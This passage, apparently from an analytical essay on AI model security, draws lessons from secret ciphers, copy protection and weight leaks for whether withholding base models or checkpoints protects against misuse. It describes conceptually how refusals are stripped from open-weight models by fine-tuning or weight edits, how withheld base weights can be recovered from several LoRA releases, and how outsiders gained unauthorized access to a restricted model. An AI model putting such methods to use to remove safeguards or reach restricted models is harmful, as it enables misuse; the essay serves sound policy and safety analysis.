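Nohl (2008) concluded from the MIFARE affair that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that a lack of peer review hurts later. A hidden design can become public or prove weak, and either can happen without the other, although people often merge the two problems.

TEA1 suffered both. Meijer and colleagues also exposed TEA2's design but found no serious weakness in the cipher itself, so European police forces lost little from the disclosure. Crypto Museum's *TEA2* dates the design to 1996–97, so it had gone about 25 years without public review. A claim that relied on TEA2 would have passed the publication test, unlike one that relied on TEA1.

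TEA3 has also resisted attack so far, though by a smaller margin. Alich and colleagues found that the part of the cipher that handles the key begins to repeat after about 2^40 steps, while a better design could have run for about 2^80. This would have allowed a shortcut against roughly three-quarters of keys if another of the cipher's inputs were at least 32 bits long, but that input has only 29 bits. None of the oddities they found led to a practical attack. ETSI cites a calculation that trying every key would take just over a million graphics cards about a year.

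Secrecy is more to blame for some weaknesses than for others. The designers of A5/2 and TEA1 weakened them on purpose, and the evidence suggests the same of GEA-1. Outside reviewers could have warned customers about deliberate weaknesses, even though the designers already knew of them. Reviewers might also have caught mistakes, such as the poor random numbers in MIFARE Classic. One table in TEA3 contains a duplicate entry that looks like an accidental change to a single bit, but Meijer and colleagues could not tell whether it was deliberate.

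Secrecy can even discourage people from examining the parts of a system that are public. One of the two critical problems that Meijer and colleagues found in TETRA affects all its ciphers, and researchers could have spotted it without the secret designs. Apparently nobody reported it for more than two decades. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the system's closed nature put researchers off.

### Which failure applies to checkpoints

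Checkpoints can suffer the first failure too, because people can leak or steal a file of weights much as they leaked the ciphers. Leaks played some part in four of the five cases, and only Crypto-1 seems to have become public purely because somebody studied the product. People could study the products because manufacturers had sold the secret inside every phone, card and radio, but customers of a closed model have nothing to take apart. A withheld base model is somewhere in between if its developer has released the aligned version.

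Secrecy did keep the full design of A5/2 from the public for about eight years, and that of TEA1 for nearly three decades. Even eight years is much longer than closed models' lead over open-weight ones, which Epoch AI put at less than two years. But the Bochum episode shows that some outsiders may have a secret well before the public does, and a dangerous model would probably attract more determined thieves than the cipher in a bus card. The ciphers' owners could also recover, though slowly, by moving to a new design, whereas a developer cannot recover from a leak by replacing the weights.

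The second failure applies less directly. Nobody will be surprised that a helpful-only model complies with harmful requests, because the developer made it to do so. A safeguard may prove weak, but secrecy contributes to that failure only if it has kept outsiders from testing the safeguard.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can turn its released model back into the base model it has withheld. Outside researchers can try, but they cannot tell how close they came without the real base model to compare against. They have to take the developer's word for it, as TETRA's customers took ETSI's word for an 80-bit key. The developer could solve this by giving a few independent testers access to both models. By contrast, anyone with an account can test a public chatbot's refusals, whether or not the company has a helpful-only version on its servers.

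### How biased is the sample?

In all of these cases, the secret design became public. Outsiders can't write papers about the flaws of a cipher whose design never leaks, so the published record would look much the same whether five in six secret ciphers had failed or five in five hundred. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often secrecy fails.

The US National Security Agency designed Skipjack in secret for a telephone-encryption chip, and the design stayed secret until the government chose to declassify it in 1998. Cryptographers have since attacked shortened versions, but no one has found a practical break of the full cipher. The US standards agency NIST eventually removed it from its standards because, as Tezcan and Leander explain, 80 bits of security no longer suffice. Skipjack shows that a design can be sound without public review, at least when the designers are among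 the best in the world and want it to be strong.

RC4 was a trade secret until somebody posted it on the internet in 1994. Web browsers and other software kept using it for two more decades, but researchers with access to the design kept finding weaknesses, and internet standards engineers banned it from secure web connections in 2015. RC4 shows that a cipher doesn't always collapse as soon as its design leaks, but it is poor evidence against the idea that hidden designs tend to have flaws.

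Neither case fully answers the objection, because both designs are public too. A fair base rate would start from a list of every secret cipher that came into use in a given period, drawn up without regard to what happened to it. For each one, it would record how long the design stayed secret and how it came out, if it did. The simplest estimate would then be:

annual exposure rate = number of exposures ÷ total years that the ciphers spent secret

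The five cases spent about 83 years secret between them, counting A5/1 and A5/2 as one case that ran from 1991 to 1999, and GEA-1 from its design in 1998. Secrecy ended in all five, which gives a rate of 5 ÷ 83, or about 6% a year. If another 45 ciphers each stayed secret for 20 years (an invented figure), the total would rise to 983 years and the rate would fall to about 0.5%. A developer whose checkpoint has to stay secret for two years would face a risk of just over 11% at the first rate and about 1% at the second.

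Outsiders probably can't compile such a list, because the agencies with the most secret ciphers have little reason to name them. The count would also have to include designs that somebody obtained without disclosing it, which would push the rate up again. To estimate how often secret designs are weak, independent experts would need to examine a random sample, including designs that never leaked. The list would have to separate ciphers shipped in millions of devices from those kept at a few guarded sites, because a closed model's checkpoints are much more like the second group.

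## What happened to copy protection

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what customers can do with films, songs and games they have paid for. To use it, film studios, record labels and game publishers have to put secrets into millions of devices, and some of the devices' owners want to extract them. Hackers have broken most of the well-known systems, but several still made money for the companies that owned them.

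### The customer as attacker

A studio that sells an encrypted film can't trust the recipient to protect the key, as two people who encrypt their messages can trust each other. The customer has to be able to watch the film, so the player must contain everything needed to decrypt it, and the customer owns the player. Anyone who wants to copy the film therefore already has the encrypted disc, the machine that decrypts it and the key somewhere inside that machine, and can work in private for as long as they like.

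The developer of an open-weight aligned model is in much the same position as a publisher of copy-protected software. Anyone who downloads the model can run and alter it without the developer's knowledge, and the same file contains both the refusals and the knowledge they are supposed to hold back. Encryption is different, because an enemy who captures an encrypted telegram still lacks the key.

A DVD player must contain a key to work, whereas nobody has put a key to the base model inside the aligned model. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, says that tying a program to one computer is easier than protecting a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while the film also needs a secret that stays hidden. A developer that wants its released model to keep refusing harmful requests has something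 like the easier task. If its safety claim also depends on keeping the base model secret, it has the harder task as well. Even the easier task had gone badly, since attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by the time of the paper.

### DVDs, music and Blu-ray

The film industry introduced DVDs in 1996 with an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each disc stored many encrypted copies of its own key, so that every manufacturer's players could decrypt one. In October 1999, the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous partners released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. They used a key from a software player whose maker had hidden it poorly.

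The designers of CSS had planned for a leaked player key. They could stop it from opening new discs by leaving out the copy of the disc key that was locked with it. But the cipher was so weak that within weeks cryptographers could open a disc without any player key, so revoking keys no longer helped. Discs with a stronger cipher would not have played on any machine already sold, so the studios went to court instead. In 2000 an American judge barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS. By then, as Biddle and colleagues describe, the code had spread through websites and newsgroups and onto T-shirts. DVDs still sold far better than the industry had expected.

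The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record labels and electronics companies, tested its technology before putting it into products. It planned to mark songs with watermarks, faint signals that devices can detect but listeners can't hear. In September 2000 it gave the public about three weeks to remove four watermarks, with prizes of up to $10,000. Contestants received sample recordings but no description of how the watermarks worked. A team led by Ed Felten reported defeating all four and gave up any prize money so that it could publish.

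After the recording industry warned of legal action, the team withdrew its paper from a conference in April 2001, then presented it elsewhere that August. SDMI suspended its work the same year without choosing any of the watermarks. The challenge was embarrassing, but finding the weaknesses after millions of people had bought the devices would have done much more damage.

HD DVD and Blu-ray discs went on sale in 2006 with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), whose designers had learned from CSS. They published the specification and used a standard cipher, so only the keys were secret. They also gave players different sets of keys, which let the licensing body block one compromised player without affecting the rest.

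Hobbyists soon began extracting keys from software players on ordinary computers. In February 2007 one of them published a key that opened every disc released until then. The licensing body demanded that websites remove it, and on 1 May users of the news site Digg reposted the number so often that the site gave up deleting it. The licensing body had meanwhile revoked the compromised software's keys, so owners had to install an update. Discs released from late May used a new key, which was also online before the end of the month.

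AACS could therefore recover in a way that CSS could not, but only for future discs, because the old key still opened every disc already sold. Likewise, changing future checkpoints does not secure one that has already leaked.

Replacing keys works best when the content quickly loses its value. Biddle and colleagues mention that satellite broadcasters changed their keys every few seconds. A pirate who takes a day to recover the key to a live football match has missed most of what viewers were paying for.

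### A master key that forty devices could reveal

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels through a cable, for example from a disc player to a television. Its designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they devised their own mathematics instead of using an established method.

A central authority held a master secret, in effect a grid S of 40 × 40 numbers. It gave each device a public list v, containing 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a private list u of 40 numbers, calculated as

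u = S v

When two devices A and B connect, they exchange public lists. Each adds up its own private numbers in the positions where the other's public list has a one. The authority chose S so that the totals match,

u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A

and the devices use this total as their shared key.

Every private number is a sum of numbers from the master grid, so anyone with enough private lists can solve for the grid as they would solve simultaneous equations. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that 40 suitable devices were enough and that the calculation took seconds. Forty devices chosen at random would be suitable about 30% of the time, and a random 50 would almost always include a suitable 40. An attacker could take the keys out of devices or buy them, as manufacturers did, at $16,000 for 10,000 pairs.

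HDCP had a blacklist for leaked device keys, but an attacker with the master secret could make new keys that weren't on it. The specification also left out how the authority generated keys, but this secrecy didn't help. Crosby and colleagues proved that every method compatible with the public part of the specification had the same flaw, and they recommended abandoning the system.

The cryptographer Niels Ferguson reached a similar conclusion that summer. He told a conference that an experienced person could recover the HDCP master key in about two weeks, but he withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law (IT World Canada, 2001). Neither warning changed the industry's plans. Five years later, CITP Blog's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP.

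In September 2010, somebody anonymously posted the master key online, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed it was real. The key could have come from an insider or from the calculation researchers had described nine years earlier. According to TechSpot, Intel expected several hundred licensees to keep using HDCP and said legal remedies were available against anyone selling devices that exploited the leak. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a report that expected the damage to come more slowly than with DVDs, because exploiting HDCP seemed to require custom hardware, while DeCSS was only a program. The replacement, HDCP version 2, used standard encryption, but Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) found bugs in the protocol.

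HDCP shows that an owner can give away a secret in pieces without publishing the whole. A developer that releases several models descended from one hidden checkpoint might worry that together they could reveal it. HDCP's mathematics doesn't apply to models, though, because training is far more complicated than adding numbers from a grid.

### Can a program hide a secret from the person running it?

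Many DRM systems rely on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand it. Ideally, people who have the obfuscated program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Cryptographers call this a "virtual black box". For AI, it would make downloading a model as safe as using it through the developer's server, except that the developer couldn't monitor or block users.

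*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) rules out a general method for achieving this by constructing programs that no obfuscator can protect. A simplified version of the idea uses two programs. The first returns a password when given a particular secret input, and otherwise returns nothing useful. The second takes a program as input and reveals a hidden bit if that program returns the right password for the secret input.

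Anyone who has the code of the password program, however badly scrambled, can feed it to the second program and learn the hidden bit. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs has practically no chance of learning it, because they have no code to feed in and would have to guess the secret input. The full proof combines the two programs into one whose entire source code can be recovered.

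The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, needs to hide only a single bit, or is allowed to produce a program that is occasionally wrong. Under widely believed assumptions, it also applies to some very shallow circuits that resemble simple neural networks.

Useful programs might still be possible to protect despite the proof by Barak and colleagues, who acknowledge that their counterexamples are contrived. They also proposed weaker definitions of obfuscation that the proof doesn't rule out. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Cryptographers have since constructed it under well-founded assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, conceded that a secure and usable version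 remained out of reach, according to Unchained.

The theorem also does not show that an aligned model must reveal its base model, or that developers cannot make refusals hard to remove. But a developer cannot assume that an all-purpose scrambling tool will work, so it has to present evidence about its own model and safeguard.

That evidence is harder to gather than ordinary test results. In a separate essay, Barak describes what he calls "fuzzy security", in which an inventor makes vague claims, somebody breaks the system, and the inventor adjusts it and tries again. Keeping the method secret is a common sign of this, because it at least postpones the break. Months of testing can show that a program works for normal users, he argued, but an attacker will look for the strange inputs that nobody tested. A developer that reports how rarely its open-weight model complied with a fixed list of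 harmful prompts has measured something closer to normal use than to attack.

In the public WhibOx competitions, designers post the source code of a program with a secret key hidden in it, and attackers try to extract the key. Designers don't have to explain their methods. WhibOx (2019) explains that the contests exist because companies needed such programs for DRM and mobile payments, secure designs were hard to find, and some firms had turned to home-made designs that relied on secret techniques.

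| Contest | What the key was for | Programs entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | Attackers broke all of them; 13 lasted more than a day and the best lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | Three survived to the end of the contest, but attackers broke them later |
| 2021 | ECDSA digital signatures | 97 | Attackers broke all of them within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA digital signatures | 47 | Attackers broke all of them; the best lasted almost five days |

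According to WhibOx (2024), the leading attackers in 2024 broke 46 programs in a contest with a first prize of $600. Their team, "kerckhoffs", included staff of Germany's federal office for information security.

The contests were in some ways harder on defenders than commercial use is. According to slides from WhibOx, the 2019 rules limited each compiled program to 20 megabytes and each run to one second, while a company can add other defences and replace its keys regularly. The results still count against relying on secret designs in programs that attackers can download. They are weaker evidence about AI models, because the attackers were looking for one exact key, while someone misusing a model needs only roughly the right behaviour.

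### One escaped copy

Copy protection has to hold against the most skilled customer, because everyone else can get a copy from that person. Biddle and colleagues based their argument on three assumptions: some users of any widely distributed work will obtain it in a form they can copy, people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link these people to one another. The "darknet" of their title is the resulting network, which in 2002 meant file-sharing services as well as friends swapping discs.

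They also distinguished between systems such as CSS, in which breaking one player breaks them all, and systems in which each player has to be broken separately. The second kind is stronger because it protects the other players, but it can't protect a film that someone has already copied from a broken one. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) summarises the problem as "break once, infringe anywhere".

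All three assumptions apply to an open-weight model whose refusals can be removed. One capable person can remove them and post the altered model, and then nobody else needs the skill to do it. The first assumption doesn't apply to a closed model's checkpoints, since no customer has a copy. The paper set aside military and industrial secrets for this reason, so it is little help in judging how likely a checkpoint is to leak. Once somebody has posted one online, the other two assumptions apply as they would to a film.

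Copies don't always spread freely. Biddle and colleagues thought even weak DRM would be highly effective if people shared files only within small, isolated groups. Lawsuits had already closed the early music servers and Napster, the first big file-sharing service. A government that stole a checkpoint might also keep it to itself. But a film studio loses at most one sale when one more person gets a copy, whereas a sufficiently dangerous model could cause a disaster even if only one group had it and never shared it.

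Marking each copy can discourage leaks. A studio that hides a different mark in every copy it sells may be able to trace a pirated copy to its buyer. A developer could do the same with copies of a helpful-only model that it gives to outside testers. The mark wouldn't stop anyone from using a leaked copy, and people who compare several marked copies can often damage the marks.

### What a delay can be worth

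Microsoft's Xbox One is probably the best example of DRM working. It went on sale in 2013 and remained largely unhacked while hackers broke into other consoles of its generation. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated the first successful attack on the start-up code built into its main chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the attack, which involves physically interfering with an original console's hardware. By then, Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years, so the protection had lasted through most of the period in which piracy could have hurt sales.

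Microsoft had advantages that an open-weight developer lacks. It designed both the chip and the software and encrypted its games for that hardware, whereas open weights have to run on computers that their users control. Pirates may also have had less reason to attack the console than it seems, because many of its games were available on PCs, where they were easier to copy.

Most game protection fails much sooner, but it can still pay for itself. Denuvo is a DRM product that makes PC games harder to copy. William Volckmann studied 86 games that used it on Steam between 2014 and 2022 and compared them by how long hackers took to crack them. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks, sales were so low that a crack made practically no difference, and he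 suggested that publishers could then remove the protection, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

Volckmann had no sales data, so he based these figures on revenue estimates from user reviews and player counts. TweakTown quotes him explaining that he also treated the timing of cracks as largely random. If hackers tend to attack the most eagerly awaited games first, games cracked early might also differ in other ways from those cracked later. Still, protection plausibly matters most in the first weeks, when most of the eager buyers are deciding whether to pay.

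The delay has become less dependable. In 2026, pirates began using a method that gives Denuvo false information from beneath Windows, and HotHardware reported that some games became playable without the protection within hours. The method is a bypass rather than a full crack, and Tom's Hardware warns that players have to turn off almost all of Windows' low-level security to use it. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued a hacker known as voices38 in September 2026. A separate group that had bypassed the protection reportedly disbanded soon afterwards, and a member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Even so, a publisher that planned on six weeks of protection in 2025 could not safely plan on it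 a year later.

### Does harm from a leaked checkpoint also come early?

Volckmann's two main figures fit a simple curve. If a crack at launch costs 20% of revenue and one after six weeks costs 5%, the loss halves every three weeks:

loss from a crack after T weeks ≈ 20% × (1/2)^(T/3)

After twelve weeks, the loss is 1.25% of revenue, so the delay has saved about 94% of what an immediate crack would have cost. This is only a rough fit to two points, but it agrees with his finding that cracks after twelve weeks hardly matter.

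Harm from a leaked checkpoint probably wouldn't fall as quickly as a publisher's losses from piracy. If nobody else released an equally capable model for a year, and a leaked one added the same risk every month until then, keeping the checkpoint secret for the first three months would avoid a quarter of the added risk. Copy protection that lasts about that long avoids nearly all of a publisher's loss. The one-year figure is invented, but it falls within Epoch AI's estimated range for how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

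The monthly risk might also rise, as computers that can run the model get cheaper and people write better tools for it and learn how to use it. But defenders may use the time too. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can let software companies use it first and repair what they find, so that a later leak does less damage. Much of the benefit of delay would then come early, as it does with games. Defenders have fewer such opportunities with pathogens, because stockpiling vaccines or improving the screening of gene orders takes longer than sending out a software update.

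A late crack costs a game's publisher little because most people willing to buy the game have already bought it. If a late leak of a checkpoint adds less risk than an early one, that may be only because the public already faces the same danger from another developer's model.

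## Can a withheld base model be recovered from released ones?

Some developers publish an aligned model and withhold its base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B. Outsiders may then try to recover the base model's exact weights, to obtain a model that behaves like the base model even if its weights differ, or to regain only the capability that safety training suppressed, such as answering questions that the released model refuses. The suppressed capability matters most for misuse and is the easiest to regain.

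### The exact weights

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) provided the first evidence that it is sometimes possible to work back from a fine-tuned model to the weights it started from. Developers had generally assumed that nobody could do this.

Their result applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular kind of fine-tuning. A model stores its weights in large grids, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a grid independently, while LoRA leaves the original grid W alone and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted grid is

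W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A each have a short side of 16, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Developers often add the correction to the original grid before they release the model, so people who download it see only W′.

Horwitz and colleagues considered an outsider who has several such models, all adapted from one hidden parent. The outsider can recover the parent because each model consists of the same W plus a correction of a restricted kind, and very few versions of W fit them all. This requires no training data, and the outsider never has to run the models. For Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, the calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, so computing power is hardly an obstacle when the conditions are met.

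The experiments covered an image classifier (ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and Mistral-7B. Horwitz and colleagues reported the average error on a logarithmic scale, which converts to these typical errors per weight:

| Model | Releases used | Typical difference between a release and its parent | Typical error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 5 in a thousand | 1 in 100 million |
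| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Mistral-7B, instruction training | 12 | 5 in 100,000 | 6 in a billion |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in a trillion |

These are absolute errors, so "1 in 100 million" means an error of 0.00000001. Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding a weight of 0.02 to 16 bits can cause an error hundreds of times larger. The recovered weights were about 8,000 to 1.2 million times closer to the parent than the released ones were.

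The method recovered a few layers poorly, which the averages don't show, but the researchers also compared the models' outputs. On a scale where zero means two images look identical, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009, compared with 0.514 for the adapted versions. The recovered Mistral models wrote text very close to the original's on average, although the results for instruction training varied a lot between runs. With preference training, the text matched well only once the researchers used eight releases, although the weights were already very close to the original's with fewer.

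### Who meets the conditions?

The researchers treated all three parent models as hidden, but the models were public, so they could check the recovered weights against the originals. They took the Stable Diffusion adaptations from a public website, where hobbyists had made them for their own purposes, but made the Mistral ones themselves. The preference training aimed to improve answers in general, not refusals specifically. The experiments therefore show that the mathematics works on real models of useful size, but the researchers did not recover a base model that a company was trying to protect.

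Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) that was exposed in this way. Some families, such as Llama 2, came in several versions, and LoRA was becoming common in training leading models, but the researchers had not seen a developer use LoRA to align several versions of one withheld base model. In their abstract, they call the assumption that earlier weights are safe "often false", which seems too strong for a danger that was still in the future.

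They also pointed out that model-sharing sites host many LoRA adaptations with a common parent. But a hobbyist who adapts gpt-oss has to start from the aligned model, because OpenAI has published nothing earlier. Comparing these adaptations would therefore recover only the aligned model, which anyone can already download. The base model would be exposed this way only if somebody with access to it released several low-rank adaptations made directly from it, so the developer has a good deal of control over whether this happens.

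Full fine-tuning is much harder to reverse, because every number in the grid can change independently, so each further release adds as many unknowns as clues. Horwitz and colleagues did not test it, and thought it was probably the hardest version of the problem. They knew of no defence against their method, but hoped developers might find a way of training that would force an outsider to collect an impractical number of releases.

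Published research had advanced only a little by May 2026. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treated the 2024 method as the state of the art, and nobody appears to have published a way of recovering exact weights after full fine-tuning. The paper added a defence for models that run on phones and similar devices. The manufacturer removes the most important part of each weight grid and compensates for it in the adaptations, which work properly only with keys stored in protected hardware. Without the keys, a protected version of the small language model GPT-2 repeated the same few characters. With them, users got the original quality for less than 1% extra computation. Attempts to recover the parent's weights produced values far from the true ones, even with many adaptations to compare.

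This defence would do little to protect an open-weight release, because everyone entitled to run the model would need the keys. The developer would have to hide them on users' own machines, as film studios hide keys in disc players. Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance, with no formal guarantee, and they exclude leaked keys and physical attacks on the hardware.

One of the paper's tests also shows that much of a model's behaviour can return while its exact weights stay hidden. An image generator's score for matching pictures to captions was 0.267 before protection and 0.118 after it. Further training on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, though the paper describes this as far below the original.

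### A model that behaves like the base model

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the researcher Jack Morris released a model called gpt-oss-20b-base. He had further trained the smaller of OpenAI's two models until it stopped acting as an assistant and went back to continuing whatever text it received. Given "What is the capital of France?", it wrote more quiz questions, as a base model might. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also gave instructions that OpenAI's version refuses to give, and that it reproduced word for word three of the six book excerpts Morris tried.

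Morris announced that the project had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training", and people began calling the base model "extracted". Critics replied that he had fine-tuned a released model rather than extracted anything, and that his name for the result was misleading.

The critics were right that Morris had not recovered the base model's weights, and he agreed with them. He calls his model a fine-tune of OpenAI's model on its Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, where he writes as jxm. He told those who questioned him that he had recovered only the base model's "distribution with some error". A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token, and two models with different weights can have similar distributions.

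This narrower claim is reasonable, but outsiders can't measure the error without the real base model. Natural-looking samples are weak evidence, since many different models can produce them. A better test would give the recovered model and the real one the same unfamiliar passages and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. OpenAI could run this test in an afternoon. Anyone else could repeat Morris's work on a model family whose base model is public and measure the error there. Morris planned to continue with models such as Alibaba's Qwen, some of which have public base models.

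The model still showed traces of the assistant. It sometimes answered as a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation between a human and an assistant. It could also still work through reasoning problems in the chat format OpenAI had designed for the original, though less well. One critic suggested that the new training had removed the model's tendency to treat every prompt as part of a chat, but not what it had learned about the assistant's character. This fits the evidence, but it doesn't establish how different the model is from the real base model. Modern base models are usually trained on many chatbot conversations from the web, and some on instruction data too, so a genuine base model might also answer politely.

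The dispute over the word "extracted" matters less for safety than the fact that the model gave answers OpenAI had trained it to refuse. Someone who wants those answers has no reason to care whether the model's weights match those of the base model OpenAI withheld. The match would matter a great deal to historians of the model and to researchers studying exactly what pretraining taught it.

### The capability that safety training suppressed

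Most people who want to misuse a model wouldn't choose its base model, because someone would first have to train it to follow instructions. The released model already follows instructions, so it would be more useful to them with its refusals removed.

Fine-tuning or direct weight edits can remove a released model's refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could do this, which is one reason it ran worst-case tests.

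Altered models are now easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tags mean that someone has removed a model's safeguards. "Abliterated" refers to direct edits to the weights, which the public radio station WYSU (2026) describes as the most common approach on the site. WYSU reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

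The count shows how widespread the practice is, but it is a poor measure of danger. Uploaders choose their own tags, the same model can appear in several versions, and many open-weight models are too weak to help much with anything dangerous. Attempts to remove safeguards also don't always fully succeed. One altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model, still refused 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its creator.

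Some of the originals are powerful, though. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Altering such a model doesn't require its base model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone was different.

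In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but another altered version by the same creator was still available on the site in November.

### How much withholding the base model adds

An attacker who wants the suppressed capability will take the cheapest available route. If the developer publishes both models, then

attacker's cost = the smaller of (cost of removing the released model's refusals) and (cost of turning the base model into a compliant assistant)

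Withholding the base model stops attackers from training it to follow instructions, but they can still remove the refusals from the released model. If removing the refusals cost $500 and training the base model cost $5,000 (both figures are invented), an attacker would spend $500 whether or not the base model was public, so hiding it would add no protection. Real attackers may gain a little more from the base model than this example suggests, because removing refusals can damage a model in other ways, and starting from the base model avoids that damage. Still, withholding the base model has little benefit when the released model has open weights and its refusals are easy to remove.

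Now suppose the developer makes refusals so durable that removing them costs $1 million. If the base model is public, an attacker can spend $5,000 on the base model instead. Hiding it raises the attacker's cost 200-fold, as long as nobody can recover it and no other developer offers an equivalent. Keeping earlier checkpoints secret therefore matters more as the safeguards added after pretraining improve. Researchers are still trying to make refusals that durable, so for most open-weight models this benefit is still in the future.

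If a developer successfully erases dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, the base model still contains that knowledge, and publishing it would make the knowledge available again. If the developer instead kept the dangerous material out of the training data, the base model never learned it and there is much less to hide. A hidden base model may also be the starting point for a more capable closed model. Exposing it could then help others build something closer to that model than to the weaker one already released.

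Withholding a base model can also help protect private fine-tuning data, which a company may well want to do for commercial reasons unrelated to misuse. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, showed that someone with both the original and the fine-tuned weights can select public documents that serve much the same purpose in training as the private data. In one test, a news classifier trained on documents selected this way scored 80%, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

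Where secrecy does add protection, a developer can lose it gradually. One low-rank release may reveal too little to recover the parent, but eight together can reveal enough, just as the keys from forty devices could reveal HDCP's master secret. Horwitz and colleagues expected later methods to need fewer releases, and noted that a developer cannot withdraw a public model once someone finds the weakness. A future method could therefore be used on files that people downloaded years earlier. Before releasing another version, a developer that wants to keep a parent hidden has to consider everything it has already released from that parent. If it has published a dozen low-rank adaptations, it should assume that the parent can be recovered.

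## How well unreleased weights have been kept

When a developer keeps every checkpoint private, outsiders have no released weights to work back from, so they can get the model only if someone steals it, leaks it or exposes it by mistake. There is no well-documented case of outsiders obtaining the weights of a flagship closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nobody has published the weights of GPT-4, for example, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. Smaller companies, and companies that gave copies to outsiders, have a worse record of keeping weights private.

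### Four cases that became public

| Model | What outsiders got | How they got it | Could the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator, October 2022 | Weights and source code | A break-in at the company's code repositories | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights of base models | Someone reposted files that Meta had shared with approved researchers | No |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee posted them | No |
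| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, with no weights reported taken | A contractor's access and a guessed location | Yes, by closing the access |

NovelAI sells subscriptions to tools that write stories and draw anime-style pictures. After a break-in, its model weights spread through file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the model at home and merged it into their own models, and NovelAI had no way to prevent this.

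LLaMA's weights leaked without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered them to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. LLaMA had no safety training, so this was a clear case of pre-alignment weights leaking. Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July, so the leak gave the public a model of this kind less than five months early.

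A model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, and testers soon ranked it close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral had watermarked the copy, but this didn't stop the employee from posting it. The copy was compressed, but someone quickly produced an uncompressed version. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the files removed, and Mensch only joked that the uploader might consider giving credit.

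Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum were using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but it still had access two weeks later, when the story came out. Anthropic had already accidentally revealed the model's existence in March by leaving documents in an unsecured data store, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model,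 invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026).

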